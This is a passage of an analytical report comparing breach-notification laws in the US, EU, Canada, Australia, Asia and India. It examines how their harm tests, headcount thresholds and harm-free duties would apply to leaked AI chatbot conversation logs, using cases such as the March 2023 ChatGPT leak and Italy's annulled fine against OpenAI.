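Many US states exempt companies from notifying people of a breach that is unlikely to harm them, and some count only financial harm. Florida exempts a company that investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably determines that the breach is unlikely to lead to identity theft or other financial harm. Arizona exempts a company if substantial economic loss is not reasonably likely. These tests can exempt leaks that a broad definition of personal information would otherwise cover. Florida's definition includes a person's name with their medical history, so it covers a named user's chat about depression. But a company could argue that the leak would humiliate the user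 without costing her money, and then not tell her.

Canada's federal privacy law requires notice when it is reasonable to believe that a breach creates a "real risk of significant harm". Significant harm includes humiliation and damage to reputation or relationships as well as financial loss. The organisation must weigh how sensitive the information is and how likely someone is to misuse it. If the risk meets this test, the organisation must notify the federal privacy commissioner and the affected individuals. It must also tell any other body that may be able to reduce the harm, which could include the issuer of an access key that a user had pasted into a chat.

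Australia requires organisations to notify the regulator and affected individuals when a reasonable person would conclude that serious harm is likely. The regulator takes "likely" to mean more probable than not, and accepts that serious harm can be psychological or reputational. An organisation that only suspects such a breach must take reasonable steps to finish assessing it within 30 days. If it acts quickly enough to prevent the serious harm, for example by getting a lost file back unopened, it does not have to notify anyone.

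| Test | When notice is due | Who makes the assessment | What happens in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, 2009 to 2013 | Significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm | The hospital, insurer or contractor | Unclear, which is one reason the department changed the rule |
| HIPAA since 2013 | Always, unless there is a low probability of compromise | The hospital, insurer or contractor, which must prove its case | Notice is due |
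| GDPR, notice to the regulator | Always, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The company that controls the data | Notice is due |
| GDPR, notice to individuals | High risk is likely | The same company, though the regulator can overrule it | No presumption, but the EDPB advises notifying |
| Florida | Always, unless financial harm is unlikely | The company, after consulting law enforcement | Notice is due |
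| Canada | Real risk of significant harm, including humiliation | The organisation | No presumption, but it must keep a record |
| Australia | Serious harm is likely | The organisation, by the standard of a reasonable person | It must investigate, but there is no presumption afterwards |

### The EU's plan to raise the threshold for regulators

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the lower of the GDPR's two notification thresholds. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, a company would have to notify the regulator of a breach only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk, which is already the test for notifying individuals. The company would have 96 hours to notify the regulator instead of 72.

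The regulators who would receive fewer reports support both changes. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the latter of which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, argued that the changes would greatly reduce paperwork without weakening the protection of personal data. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* adds that companies would have more time to investigate before deciding whether they need to notify. The extra day probably matters less than the threshold. In White & Case (2026), the lawyer Hickman expects the later deadline to make very little difference to most companies because first reports are sketchy anyway and the details follow later.

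The main argument against the higher threshold is that the lower one protects individuals when a company underestimates a risk. At present, a company that finds some risk, but not a high one, has to tell the regulator, which can decide that the risk is high after all and order the company to tell its users. Under the proposal, a company that makes this misjudgement would tell nobody, and the regulator would have no report from which to correct the mistake. Reports of lower-risk breaches may also help a regulator notice that several companies have suffered the same attack.

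The member states have tried to answer part of this objection. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, keeps the duties to assess each breach individually and to document it. It also asks the EDPB for public lists of circumstances in which a high risk is likely and unlikely, to be reviewed at least every three years. A company could not stay silent just because neither list covered its breach. The duties to assess and document preserve the evidence, but a regulator would have to know about a breach before it could ask for the file.

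The proposal is still some way from becoming law. The member states were due to agree a position in June 2026, but Germany and seven others asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the industry association AAVIT. In October they agreed a position that keeps both the higher threshold and the 96-hour deadline, Lewis Silkin reports. Negotiations with the European Parliament begin only after it agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, and it had not done so by late October.

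Parliament may not accept the whole package. Its members discussed a first draft report in July, according to Tar's *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (2026). *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online tracking. According to noyb's account in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser rules, the centre-left wants to keep the present ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the changes. Most of the public argument concerns the use of personal data to train AI, not the breach rules. With the regulators' support, the breach rules may well survive.

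### A leak of mental-health chats under HIPAA and the GDPR

Suppose an AI company runs a support assistant for two mental-health clinics, one in Ohio and one in Dublin. Each has 300 patients, who write to the assistant between appointments about self-harm, drinking and their marriages. The company stores the chats under patient numbers and keeps the matching names on a separate system.

On 20 June, a company discovers that an outsider has had a stolen staff password since 1 June, and with it access to all 600 patients' chats. The company changes the password that day. It keeps access records for only a week, and the remaining records show that the outsider opened nothing. Nobody knows what the outsider did before 14 June.

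HIPAA applies to the Ohio chats, because the company is the clinic's contractor. The clinic and the company start from the presumption that a breach has occurred and go through the factors:

- **The information.** The chats are about as sensitive as health information gets. The names are missing, but patients mention their jobs, their children and their towns, and language models have become good at identifying people from such details. This factor favours notice.
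- **The recipient.** The outsider is unknown, has no duty of confidentiality and used a stolen password. This favours notice too.
- **Whether anyone viewed it.** For the last week, the company can show that nobody did. For the thirteen days before that, it can show nothing.
- **Mitigation.** The new password keeps the outsider out but does nothing about copies the outsider may already have, and there is nobody to ask for a promise to delete them.

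The clinic can't demonstrate a low probability of compromise, so it must write to all 300 patients within 60 days. If complete access records had shown that no one accessed the chats, the third factor might have outweighed the others, as it does for the recovered laptop.

The Dublin clinic is the controller under the GDPR, so it decides whether to notify, using what the company tells it. The breach clearly reaches the first level, because the clinic can't say that a risk to its patients is unlikely when a stranger may have read about their self-harm. It must therefore notify Ireland's Data Protection Commission, within 72 hours if feasible.

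The second level, which requires the clinic to tell its patients if a high risk is likely, is harder to apply. A cautious clinic would decide that a high risk is likely, since the EDPB regards damage as likely when health data leaks. A clinic anxious about its reputation could argue otherwise because the records show no access, the names were on another system, and no chat has surfaced. Under HIPAA, the Ohio clinic could not rely on the missing thirteen days in this way. The Dublin clinic could, but its argument would be weak. Its success would depend on the commission, which has the clinic's report and can order it to write to the patients.

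If the Digital Omnibus became law in the form the member states want, the Dublin clinic could use the same weak argument to avoid telling the commission as well. The commission would learn of the leak only if a patient's chats turned up somewhere or an employee reported the clinic.

The two laws can also disagree when the facts are clear. Suppose complete records show that the outsider opened only some messages in which patients rearranged appointments. The Ohio clinic would struggle to call the probability of compromise low, even though the messages were routine, because an unknown person viewed health information and may have kept it. The Dublin clinic would still report to the commission, but it could reasonably decide not to write to the patients, because the messages didn't name them and a changed appointment poses no high risk.

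### When the company that leaked makes the decision

The main objection to harm tests is that the organisation with the most to lose from a notice decides whether to send one. If it decides that the risk is low, outsiders may never hear of the leak and so can't challenge the decision. It may also lack evidence, because many companies delete access records after a while to save space, and an intruder with valid credentials can look like an ordinary employee, as Uber found at Fireworks AI.

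Placing the burden of proof on the company works fairly well when evidence is missing. Under HIPAA, a company without records can't show a low probability of compromise, so it has to notify, which gives it a reason to keep better records. The EDPB reasons similarly about one of its ransomware cases. Skilled attackers can erase their traces, so unless the company keeps a copy of its access records out of their reach, it can't treat an empty record as proof that nobody took anything. Canada's and Australia's tests are weaker here because they require grounds for believing that harm will follow, and poor records can leave a company without any.

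Placing the burden of proof on a company is less effective when the company misjudges its own case, because it has to prove something only if somebody asks. Sentara Hospitals, a health system in Virginia and North Carolina, mailed 577 patients' billing details to wrong addresses but reported a breach affecting only eight people. It had decided that a letter without a diagnosis or treatment details did not count. The health department disagreed, and in 2019 Sentara paid $2.175 million to settle. The department had found out through a complaint that Sentara had sent someone another patient's bill. The theft of conversation logs is less likely to be discovered this way, because the thief will not complain to the regulator.

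When the department was writing the 2013 rule, one commenter suggested that hospitals hire an outside organisation to assess each incident. The department argued in the Federal Register that this was unnecessary because the burden of proof and the duty to keep written assessments gave hospitals enough incentive to be diligent. Its audits can't do much to test that belief. In a round that began in 2016, it audited 166 hospitals, insurers and other covered bodies and 41 contractors, a tiny fraction of those the law covers.

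Written assessments are useful once a regulator has a reason to look at them. Ireland's data protection commission fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020, partly for reporting a breach late and partly for documenting it too poorly for the commission to check whether it had complied. But Twitter had eventually reported that breach. Companies keep the internal records required by the GDPR and HIPAA in their own files until somebody requests them.

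Florida has a better arrangement. A company that decides not to notify individuals must put its reasons in writing, keep them for five years and send them to the state within 30 days. The state then learns of a leak even when the individuals don't, and can question the decision while notice would still be useful. This adds little work for the company, which has to write the assessment anyway. But it depends on state staff reading the submissions, and it can't catch a company that never investigates. The EU could add the same requirement to the Digital Omnibus, perhaps as a short summary of each breach that a company judged to be below the new threshold.

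Conversation logs raise a further problem that better supervision would not solve, because the harm a leaked chat can do often depends on facts that only the user knows. A woman's message about leaving her husband may be merely embarrassing, or it may put her in danger if he sees it. The company can't tell which, and even a rough guess would require searching the private messages of everyone affected. The consumer groups who opposed the 2009 standard argued that people should assess their own risk, and this argument is stronger for chats than for the hospital bills and insurance forms they had in mind. The harm from stolen weights is even harder to assess because it depends on what a stranger later does with the model. Some frontier AI laws avoid the need for this prediction by applying only after someone has died or been injured.

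First impressions of a leak can be badly wrong. If Notion had applied a harm test while its stolen files still looked like synthetic test data, it could have recorded the incident as harmless and closed the case.

The EDPB could settle much of this in advance if it is allowed to write its two lists. It could class any breach of conversation logs as high-risk unless the company's access records show that nobody opened them. Companies would then have much less to judge, and a strong reason to keep access records for longer than a week.

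## Duties triggered by the number of people affected

Many breach-notice laws attach duties to the number of people affected, which is easier to establish than what will happen to them. In most of these laws, the number determines whether a regulator or the press must also be notified, and how soon. It seldom determines whether the affected people themselves must be told.

### HIPAA at 499, 500 and 501 patients

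Suppose a hospital in Ohio discovers on 5 January 2026 that a stranger has copied its patients' chats with an AI assistant. All the patients live in Ohio, and the hospital can't rebut HIPAA's presumption of breach. The hospital must write to each affected patient, however many there are, by 6 March, 60 days after discovery.

If the stranger took 499 patients' chats, the hospital can log the breach and wait until the year ends to tell the health department. The report is then due within 60 days, by 1 March 2027.

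If the breach affects 500 patients, the hospital falls under the stricter tier in the eCFR's *Notification to the Secretary* and must report to the department when it notifies the patients. That is almost a year earlier than if the breach affected 499. The department also adds the hospital to its public list of breaches. According to the Federal Register, Congress required that list only for breaches involving more than 500 people, but the department includes those of exactly 500.

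If the breach affects 501 patients, the hospital must also notify the press, because the media rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification to the media* (2020), applies to breaches involving "more than 500 residents of a State or jurisdiction". One duty starts at 500 and the other at 501 only because Congress worded the two clauses differently.

The media rule also counts each state separately. Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces the department's example of a breach affecting 600 people, split equally between Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The organisation must notify the department because the breach affects more than 500 people in total, but it need not notify the press because only 200 of them live in each place. On the same reasoning, a telehealth service that leaked 20,000 patients' chats, 400 from each state, would not have to notify the press, but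 a hospital that leaked the records of 501 patients in one state would.

### Health apps and state attorneys general

The FTC's parallel rule for sellers of personal health records uses nearly the same numbers. The FTC says sellers must notify the press when a breach affects 500 or more residents of a state, so a health app that leaks exactly 500 Ohioans' records must do so, but a hospital would not have to.

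Under the FTC's 2009 rule, a company had to tell the agency about a breach affecting 500 or more people within ten business days of discovering it, but could take up to 60 days to tell users. Under the current text, in CustomsMobile's *Timeliness of notification*, the company must tell the agency at the same time as the users. This gives the company time to investigate before it reports, as hospitals have. But if it takes the full 60 days, the FTC learns of the breach too late to press it to warn users earlier.

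States set their own thresholds for reporting a breach to the attorney general. In California, a company that has to notify more than 500 residents must send the attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying them. Texas requires a report when at least 250 residents are affected, within 30 days of the company determining that a breach occurred. New York and Massachusetts require a report even if only one resident is affected. A leak of 400 residents' clinic letters would therefore have to be reported to the attorney general in Texas but not in California.

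### Laws in which the count decides more

In South Korea, a company must tell the people whose data it has leaked, however few they are, according to Prighter's *Notification and Reporting of Divulgence of Personal Information*. It must also tell the regulator within 72 hours if the leak involves at least 1,000 people, if it involves sensitive information or official identity numbers, or if somebody broke into the system illegally from outside, according to Prighter's *Reporting on Divulgence of Personal Information*. The company need not report to the regulator if it has found out how the data escaped and has substantially reduced the risk, for example by getting the data back.

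For AI companies, the number of people affected will probably matter less than the other two triggers. Sensitive information in Korean law includes health, sex life and political views, so a company that leaked thirty people's chats would have to report the leak if one person had mentioned an illness.

Japan also requires a report when a leak affects more than 1,000 people. It too requires reports of smaller leaks that involve sensitive data, a risk of financial loss or a suspected malicious act. But Japan applies the same test to notifying individuals. If a company in Osaka mistakenly emails 900 customers' names and addresses to the wrong supplier, it may not have to tell anyone, including the customers.

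China's privacy law sets no minimum number of affected people for reporting a leak. Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, also require a faster report of the biggest leaks. A leak of a million people's personal information counts as a "relatively major" incident, which an ordinary network operator must report to the provincial internet regulator within four hours.

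| Duty | Number that triggers it | What the company must do | What happens below the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, health department | 500 people | Report when it writes to patients, within 60 days | It reports after the end of the year |
| HIPAA, press | More than 500 residents of one state | Tell prominent news outlets within 60 days | No notice to the press |
| FTC health rule, press | 500 residents of one state | Tell prominent news outlets within 60 days | No notice to the press |
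| California attorney general | More than 500 residents | Send a sample notice within 15 days of telling residents | Residents still get their notice |
| Texas attorney general | 250 residents | Report within 30 days | Residents still get their notice |
| South Korea, regulator | 1,000 people | Report within 72 hours | People still get their notice, and sensitive data or hacking triggers a report |
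| Japan, regulator and individuals | More than 1,000 people | Tell both | Possibly no notice, unless one of the exceptions applies |
| China, 2025 measures | 1 million people | Report within four hours | The general privacy law still applies |

South Korea now also uses the number of people affected to set penalties. Since 11 September 2026, a company that leaks the data of more than 10 million people intentionally or through gross negligence can be fined up to 10 per cent of its revenue, according to Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026). The same reform requires companies to warn people within 72 hours of some suspected leaks.

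### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

The best-known leak of chatbot data shows how much these details can matter. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the cause was a bug in an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to reach a cache, a fast temporary store of user information. The servers shared connections to the cache, and each connection handled one request after another. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer, the answer stayed in the connection and went to the next request that used it. Usually this caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the type the next request expected, and ChatGPT showed it to the wrong user.

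At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI accidentally introduced a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users saw the titles of another user's chats in their own history, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. Over the next nine hours, some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, could also see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type and expiry date, and the last four digits of the card number. Others received a confirmation email meant for someone else. At 7:50 a.m. a user reported the fault, and OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the bug that day.

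OpenAI estimated that the payment details of 1.2 per cent of the Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window might have been visible to other users. It believed that very few of these subscribers' details were actually seen. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people's chat titles appeared in other users' histories.

**South Korea.** The Plus subscribers included 687 Koreans. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on its own initiative after seeing OpenAI's public notice and the news coverage, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. The commission did not find sufficient grounds to conclude that OpenAI had neglected its duty to protect the data, according to Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI*. In July 2023 it fined the company 3.6 million won, less than $3,000,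 only for failing to report the leak.

OpenAI had to report because the rules at the time were much stricter for online services than for other organisations. An older page from the commission, the PIPC, gives a threshold of 1,000 people for most organisations but one user for online services, which had to report within 24 hours. A reform later in 2023 replaced these standards with the current three triggers.

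Under today's triggers, the payment details alone would not have required a report. The leak affected 687 Koreans, fewer than the 1,000 that trigger a report, a name with part of a card number is neither sensitive information nor an official identity number, and no outsider broke in. OpenAI would still have had to tell the 687 people, as it did in 2023.

The chat titles might change that answer, because ChatGPT names each chat after its subject, and a Korean user's history might have included a title about an illness or a sexual problem. Showing one such title to a stranger could have triggered the sensitive-information rule, however many people were affected. OpenAI would have had to look through the exposed titles to find out, and the reports of the Korean case cover only the payment data.

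The reform therefore narrowed the duty for a chatbot company with a small leak of ordinary data and widened it for organisations that had previously reported only leaks affecting at least 1,000 people. According to Asia Business Daily, public bodies' reports rose from 16 to 52 after a single sensitive record or a single hack became enough to require one. The newspaper calls this a 3.8-fold rise, but its figures give 3.25. Part of the rise may reflect more leaks, but many small, serious cases probably went unreported under the old threshold.

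The GDPR has no headcount threshold, so the dispute in Italy was over which regulator OpenAI should have told. OpenAI reported the leak to Ireland's regulator on 23 March, within 72 hours, with a breakdown by country that listed 440 Italians. It assumed the Irish regulator would pass this on. It also emailed the users and published its post the next day. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, received no report and learned of the leak from the press.

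In *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), Garante Privacy reasoned that OpenAI should have notified the regulator of every EU country whose residents the leak involved, including Italy's. A company with a main office in the EU can deal with one lead regulator, in the country where that office is, but OpenAI had no EU office on 20 March. It founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, the day after it reported to Ireland. OpenAI argued that it had acted in good faith while already setting up the Irish company, but the Garante replied that a planned office did not count.

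The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but only €320,000 of that was for the missing notification. Most of the fine was for other matters that the Garante examined after the leak drew its attention to ChatGPT, such as how the company used personal data for training. The Garante rated the notification violation as low in seriousness, partly because it involved only 440 Italians and ordinary data, and partly because OpenAI had told a regulator, though the wrong one. The number of people did not affect whether OpenAI had to report the leak, but it helped to reduce the fine for the missing notification. That fine still came to about €727 for each affected Italian, compared with roughly $4 for each affected Korean.

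OpenAI never had to pay it. On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the entire order because the Garante had no power to issue it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Irish regulator had become OpenAI's lead regulator on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened its case but before it reached a decision. The Garante sent Ireland the ongoing violations and kept those it considered finished, including the missed notification. The court found no legal basis for that division and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland.

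After deciding this, the court did not consider OpenAI's other objections, so it remains undecided whether reporting to Ireland alone was enough. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the ruling a procedural defeat for the Garante that is in practice a defeat on the merits. Under the court's reasoning, the Garante could have avoided the procedural defeat by deciding the case before 15 February 2024, less than eleven months after the leak. A regulator that learns of a breach only from newspapers has less of that time left.

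### Counting the people in conversation logs

In March 2023 OpenAI had to compare several sets of records to work out whose payment details it had exposed. Counting the people affected is harder when conversation logs leak, because a log identifies at most an account, and the thresholds are based on the number of people.

Some logs don't identify user accounts. Fireworks AI could count the Notion chats it lost, but for the most part it could not count the people who wrote them. A company in that position may not know whether 500 people's data has leaked until its customer tells it.

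The number of people affected can exceed the number of users because chats often contain other people's data. Suppose a hospital's AI contractor leaks the logs of 300 doctors who use an assistant to draft letters, and each doctor has pasted in two patients' notes. The contractor might report 300 accounts, but HIPAA's thresholds depend on the number of patients affected, which could be 600. The hospital would then have to report the breach promptly to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services and, if more than 500 of the patients live in one state, notify the press. An accurate count requires searching the logs for every patient, including those a doctor describes without naming.

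The number of accounts affected can be higher or lower than the number of people affected. A couple may share one login, or an office of eight may share one subscription, while a single user may have separate accounts for home and work. State thresholds are also hard to apply because they depend on how many of the state's residents were affected. A chatbot company often has only a user's email address and approximate location, so it may not know whether someone who logs in from Nevada lives in California. If a company places 480 affected users in California and can't place another 60 anywhere, it doesn't know whether it has passed a threshold of 500 residents.

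The company also has to decide whether to treat multiple intrusions as one breach, because California's threshold applies to each breach separately. If each of the two intrusions at Fireworks in October 2026 had exposed 300 Californians' data, the company would have had to notify the attorney general only if it treated them as one breach.

The number of people affected is a poor measure of how bad a leak is, even when the count is accurate. If a hospital leaks one patient's account of planning suicide to her employer, it has to write to her but can wait until the following year to tell the health department. If it leaks 500 patients' appointment times, it must tell the department within 60 days. South Korea and Japan avoid this problem by requiring a report when sensitive data leaks, however few people are affected. For conversation logs, that trigger matters more than the count, and a state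 that wanted to protect chatbot users could add it without changing its numerical threshold.

### Reports at exactly 500

A threshold gives an organisation a reason to undercount the people affected. A hospital that finds 510 patients in a leak could stay off the public list by deciding that a dozen of them don't qualify. If many hospitals did this, reports would cluster just below 500.

Outsiders can't check whether organizations trim their counts to stay under 500, because the public list starts there. The health department publishes only totals for smaller breaches. Its report to Congress for 2022 counted about 64,000 of them, affecting about 257,000 people, an average of four each. Most must have been very small incidents such as misaddressed letters, and a hundred hospitals that had trimmed their figures to 490 would be hard to detect in such a total. The department has the individual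 reports and could resolve this by publishing how many fall between 450 and 499.

The hospital's incentive to undercount is probably modest. It must write to the patients however many there are, so undercounting lets it avoid only a prompt report and some publicity, and a single patient who complains can expose the undercount.

The public list does show a different kind of bunching, at 500 and 501. Organisations that reach the deadline before they finish counting often enter one of these figures as a placeholder. Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024 and reported 500 people to the health department that July. The number eventually rose to about 193 million, making it the largest health-data breach on record. Placeholders let the department learn of a breach early, and a company still searching millions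 of chats for patients' names would probably need one too. But readers of the list can't tell whether "500" is a final count or a placeholder.

### Stolen weights and the headcount

If a thief takes only a company's model weights, no customer's account or conversation has leaked, so the number of people affected is zero under every threshold in the table.

A regulator could argue that a much higher number of people are affected, because models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. When Garante Privacy assessed how many Italians were affected by OpenAI's use of personal data, it counted 1.8 million monthly users and, potentially, everyone in the country with information on the public web. Under the same approach, the theft of nearly any large language model's weights would pass even China's threshold of a million people.

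Neither figure would help a regulator decide which thefts matter. Stealing a shop's recommendation model trained on 10 million customers' purchases would count as a huge breach, while stealing a model that could help an amateur break into a power company's network might not count as a breach at all if its developer had removed the names from its training text.

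## Duties that apply regardless of harm, and what notices achieve

If a company must disclose leaks regardless of harm, it doesn't have to make the predictions and counts that the other triggers require. But this duty also produces notices about leaks that would have hurt nobody, and researchers disagree about how much good notices do.

### California's acquisition trigger

California's statute, as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires a business to notify residents if an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or if the business reasonably believes that one has. The duty applies regardless of what that person wants the data for or is likely to do with it.

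The company still has to judge whether anyone acquired the data. If it kept no access records, it must decide whether it is reasonable to believe that an intruder copied anything, and California law, unlike HIPAA, does not presume a breach. A company with poor records could therefore avoid reporting an incident in California that a hospital would have to report under HIPAA, even though only HIPAA has a risk assessment that can excuse notice.

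The definition of a breach also covers only an acquisition that "compromises the security, confidentiality, or integrity" of the information. A company might argue that a security researcher who acquired the files and then deleted them compromised nothing. That argument is weak for conversation logs, because they are no longer confidential once a stranger has read them.

The statute exempts employees and agents who acquire data in good faith for the company's purposes, as long as nobody misuses it or discloses it further. This protects an engineer who copies a log to fix a fault, but not one who copies a month of logs out of curiosity.

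### Laws triggered by access

Acquisition is a sensible trigger for disclosure when the data is card numbers, because a thief who scrolls past ten thousand without saving any can't do much with them. But someone who reads private chats on screen can describe them to a newspaper without copying them.

Florida counts unauthorised access as a breach, but its financial-harm test exempts many leaks that involve only access. New York has counted access as well as acquisition since 2019, and its statute lists signs of access, such as evidence that somebody viewed, used or altered the data. A 2021 California bill, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have required state agencies to notify residents whose data an unauthorised person had "acquired or accessed". California's rule for businesses still covers only acquisition.

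An access trigger also depends on good records. A company that leaves a folder of logs open to the internet, as 302.ai did, may not know how many strangers opened it. Unless the law presumes access, the company can say it has no evidence of access.

### The safe harbour for encrypted logs

Most breach-notice laws exempt encrypted data because a thief can't read it without the key. California's exemption requires encryption that experts generally accept as secure. It does not apply if the thief also took the key and the company reasonably believes the key would make the data readable. HIPAA's breach rule covers only "unsecured" health information, which excludes properly encrypted files. Under the GDPR, a company does not have to tell individuals about a breach if encryption has made their data unreadable to outsiders.

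This exemption will help AI companies less than it helps a firm that loses a laptop. A model needs the readable text of a conversation to answer it, so the company's systems decrypt logs all the time. A thief who logs in with a stolen staff password may see the same readable text that the staff member would. The company can't then rely on its disks having been encrypted, so the exemption mainly covers stolen drives and backups.

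Chats also stay sensitive for longer than card numbers, which expire within a few years. A conversation about an abortion or a crime could still hurt the user twenty years later. A thief can keep an encrypted file until the key leaks or the encryption weakens, and California's statute has no express provision for encryption that fails years after the theft.

### India's rule

India has adopted a much broader duty. Under *Rule 7*, as DPDP Wiki reproduces it from the official text of November 2025, a company that becomes aware of "any personal data breach" must notify every affected person and the country's Data Protection Board. The act behind the rule, also quoted by DPDP Wiki, defines a breach as any unauthorised processing of personal data, or its accidental disclosure, use or loss, that compromises its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The duty has no list of reportable data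 types, headcount threshold or harm test. A company would have to tell an Indian user about a leak of her chats about an affair and her debts, which California's list omits, and even about a leak of a request for a recipe.

The company must tell users without delay, through their accounts or registered contact details. It must also send the Board an initial description without delay and a detailed report within 72 hours, though the Board can allow more time. A company that fails to notify can face a penalty of up to 200 crore (2 billion) rupees, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025).

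The rule takes effect on 13 May 2027. In January 2026 the responsible ministry proposed bringing some of the rules forward by six months for the largest data holders, a group that would include Google and Microsoft, according to *Meity may cut compliance timeline for key DPDP rules to 12 months* (Aryan, 2026). *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma, 2026) reported that the May date had not changed as of September.

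India's rule still requires some prediction of harm, because the notice must describe the likely "consequences relevant to her", meaning the affected person. If card numbers are stolen, a company can send everyone the same sentence about fraud. The consequences of stolen conversation logs depend on what each user wrote, so the company must either search the chats or write something vague. Many notices will probably be vague, since the rule only requires companies to describe the consequences to the best of their knowledge. Still, a bad prediction would only make the notice less useful, whereas under a harm test it could mean the user gets no notice.

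The prescribed channels can't reach people who appear only in somebody else's chats, since they have no account with the company.

One objection, in an article on SCC Online, an Indian legal site, is that without a harm threshold even trivial unauthorised access requires notice, which is likely to increase compliance work and weaken the protection.

### The FTC's position on silence

The United States has no general federal breach-notice law, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 2022 blog post, the FTC argued that this power sometimes creates "a de facto breach disclosure requirement", for example when a company's silence makes harm to affected people more likely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Blog* (2022) notes that, on this view, a company may have to notify people even where no state breach law applies.

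This could matter for a leak like the one at MyLovely.AI, where the stolen email addresses and explicit prompts were probably not reportable under California's list. The FTC could argue that silence left users unprepared for blackmail. To call a practice unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. People can hardly avoid the consequences of a leak they haven't heard of. The company's best defence would be that the injury isn't substantial, since under the FTC's own 1980 policy on unfairness, emotional harm is not ordinarily enough.

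The FTC's version of the duty therefore covers any kind of data but still depends on harm. It has no fixed deadline, and because the FTC stated it in a blog post, it doesn't bind companies as a rule would. It also overlaps with cases about misleading notices, two of which appear in a JD Supra article. SkyMed falsely told customers that its investigation had found no compromised health information, and SpyFone allegedly misrepresented that it had hired a forensic firm after a breach. An AI company that tells users their leaked chats were anonymous takes a similar risk if the chats contain names.

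### The argument for notifying regardless of harm

The argument for a duty to notify regardless of harm starts from the claim that companies can't foresee harm. This is very plausible for conversation logs, where the danger often depends on facts that only the user knows, but less plausible for a misdirected spreadsheet that a business partner deletes within the hour. The claim also supports only a duty to notify when harm is in doubt, which HIPAA's presumption of breach already imposes, so a broader duty needs further justification.

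It bases this on the claim that companies are biased towards finding the risk low. That bias matters less if the law doesn't ask them to assess the risk. Under California's law, a company can still persuade itself that nobody acquired anything. But whether an intruder copied a file is a narrower question than whether someone will be harmed as a result, and a company can often answer it from access records.

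The last premise is that delay harms victims. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), cite an estimate by the survey firm Javelin that losses from identity theft are 21 per cent lower when victims detect it within the first week. Someone who has pasted a working password into a chat also benefits from hearing early. Assessing harm takes time, and vendors can add to the delay. According to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement* (2025), when a vendor leaks data, the 30-day deadline for the data's owner begins only once the vendor has told the owner. But early notices can be wrong, as Fireworks AI's first bulletin was.

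Even if all three premises hold, a harm-free duty and a strong presumption of breach lead to the same result in most cases, because both require notice when the facts are unclear. They differ when a company concludes that it can show a leak was harmless. The harm-free duty still requires notice, which is pointless if the company is right but gives people information they need if it is wrong. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on how often companies wrongly reach that conclusion and on how burdensome pointless notices are. The frequency of these errors is very hard to measure because the leaks usually stay hidden.

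### Notice fatigue

Critics say the main drawback of pointless letters is notice fatigue. The legal scholar Fred Cate, whom Romanosky and colleagues cite, argued that people may become desensitised if they receive too many notices. A user who gets a letter about every misdirected email may throw away the one about her therapy chats. Cate also doubted notices in general. He argued that they are a needless expense if breaches cause no harm, and that if breaches do cause harm, notices do too little and merely shift the burden to the victim.

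Many people ignore breach letters. Romanosky and colleagues cite an FTC survey in which 44 per cent of identity-theft victims had ignored them. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 per cent of 163,000 people took up free credit monitoring, a service that watches for new loans in their name. Kesari puts the usual take-up at 9 to 30 per cent.

These figures show that few people act, but not that the number of letters is the reason. Testing that would require comparing people who had received many letters with people who had received few. The nearest thing to evidence is that Romanosky and colleagues found some sign that the laws were working about a year after adoption, but none six months later. They suggest that people may have become desensitised, but they didn't test this.

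Uninformative letters are another explanation. According to a 2007 study that Romanosky and colleagues cite, very few letters said which data the company had lost or gave a contact for help. California now requires headings such as "What Happened?" and "What You Can Do", but a company need only list the types of information involved. A user with 600 conversations in her account would learn that "medical information" had leaked, but not whether that meant a question about hay fever or one about an overdose. Notion let people download their own exposed chats, which gave them far more to act on.

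It may also be reasonable to ignore a letter about a stolen card, because surveys that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that businesses bear around 90 per cent of the cost of identity fraud. Banks don't reimburse people for leaked conversations, so people might read a letter about those more carefully.

A law could also reduce fatigue by varying the form of the notice. A company might list minor leaks on a page in the user's account and send a direct message about serious ones. Sorting leaks this way still requires a judgement about harm, but users could find a leak on the page even if the company had underrated it. Fatigue is a good reason not to send a letter about a trivial leak, but on this evidence it is a weak reason to keep the leak secret.

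### Whether the laws reduce identity theft

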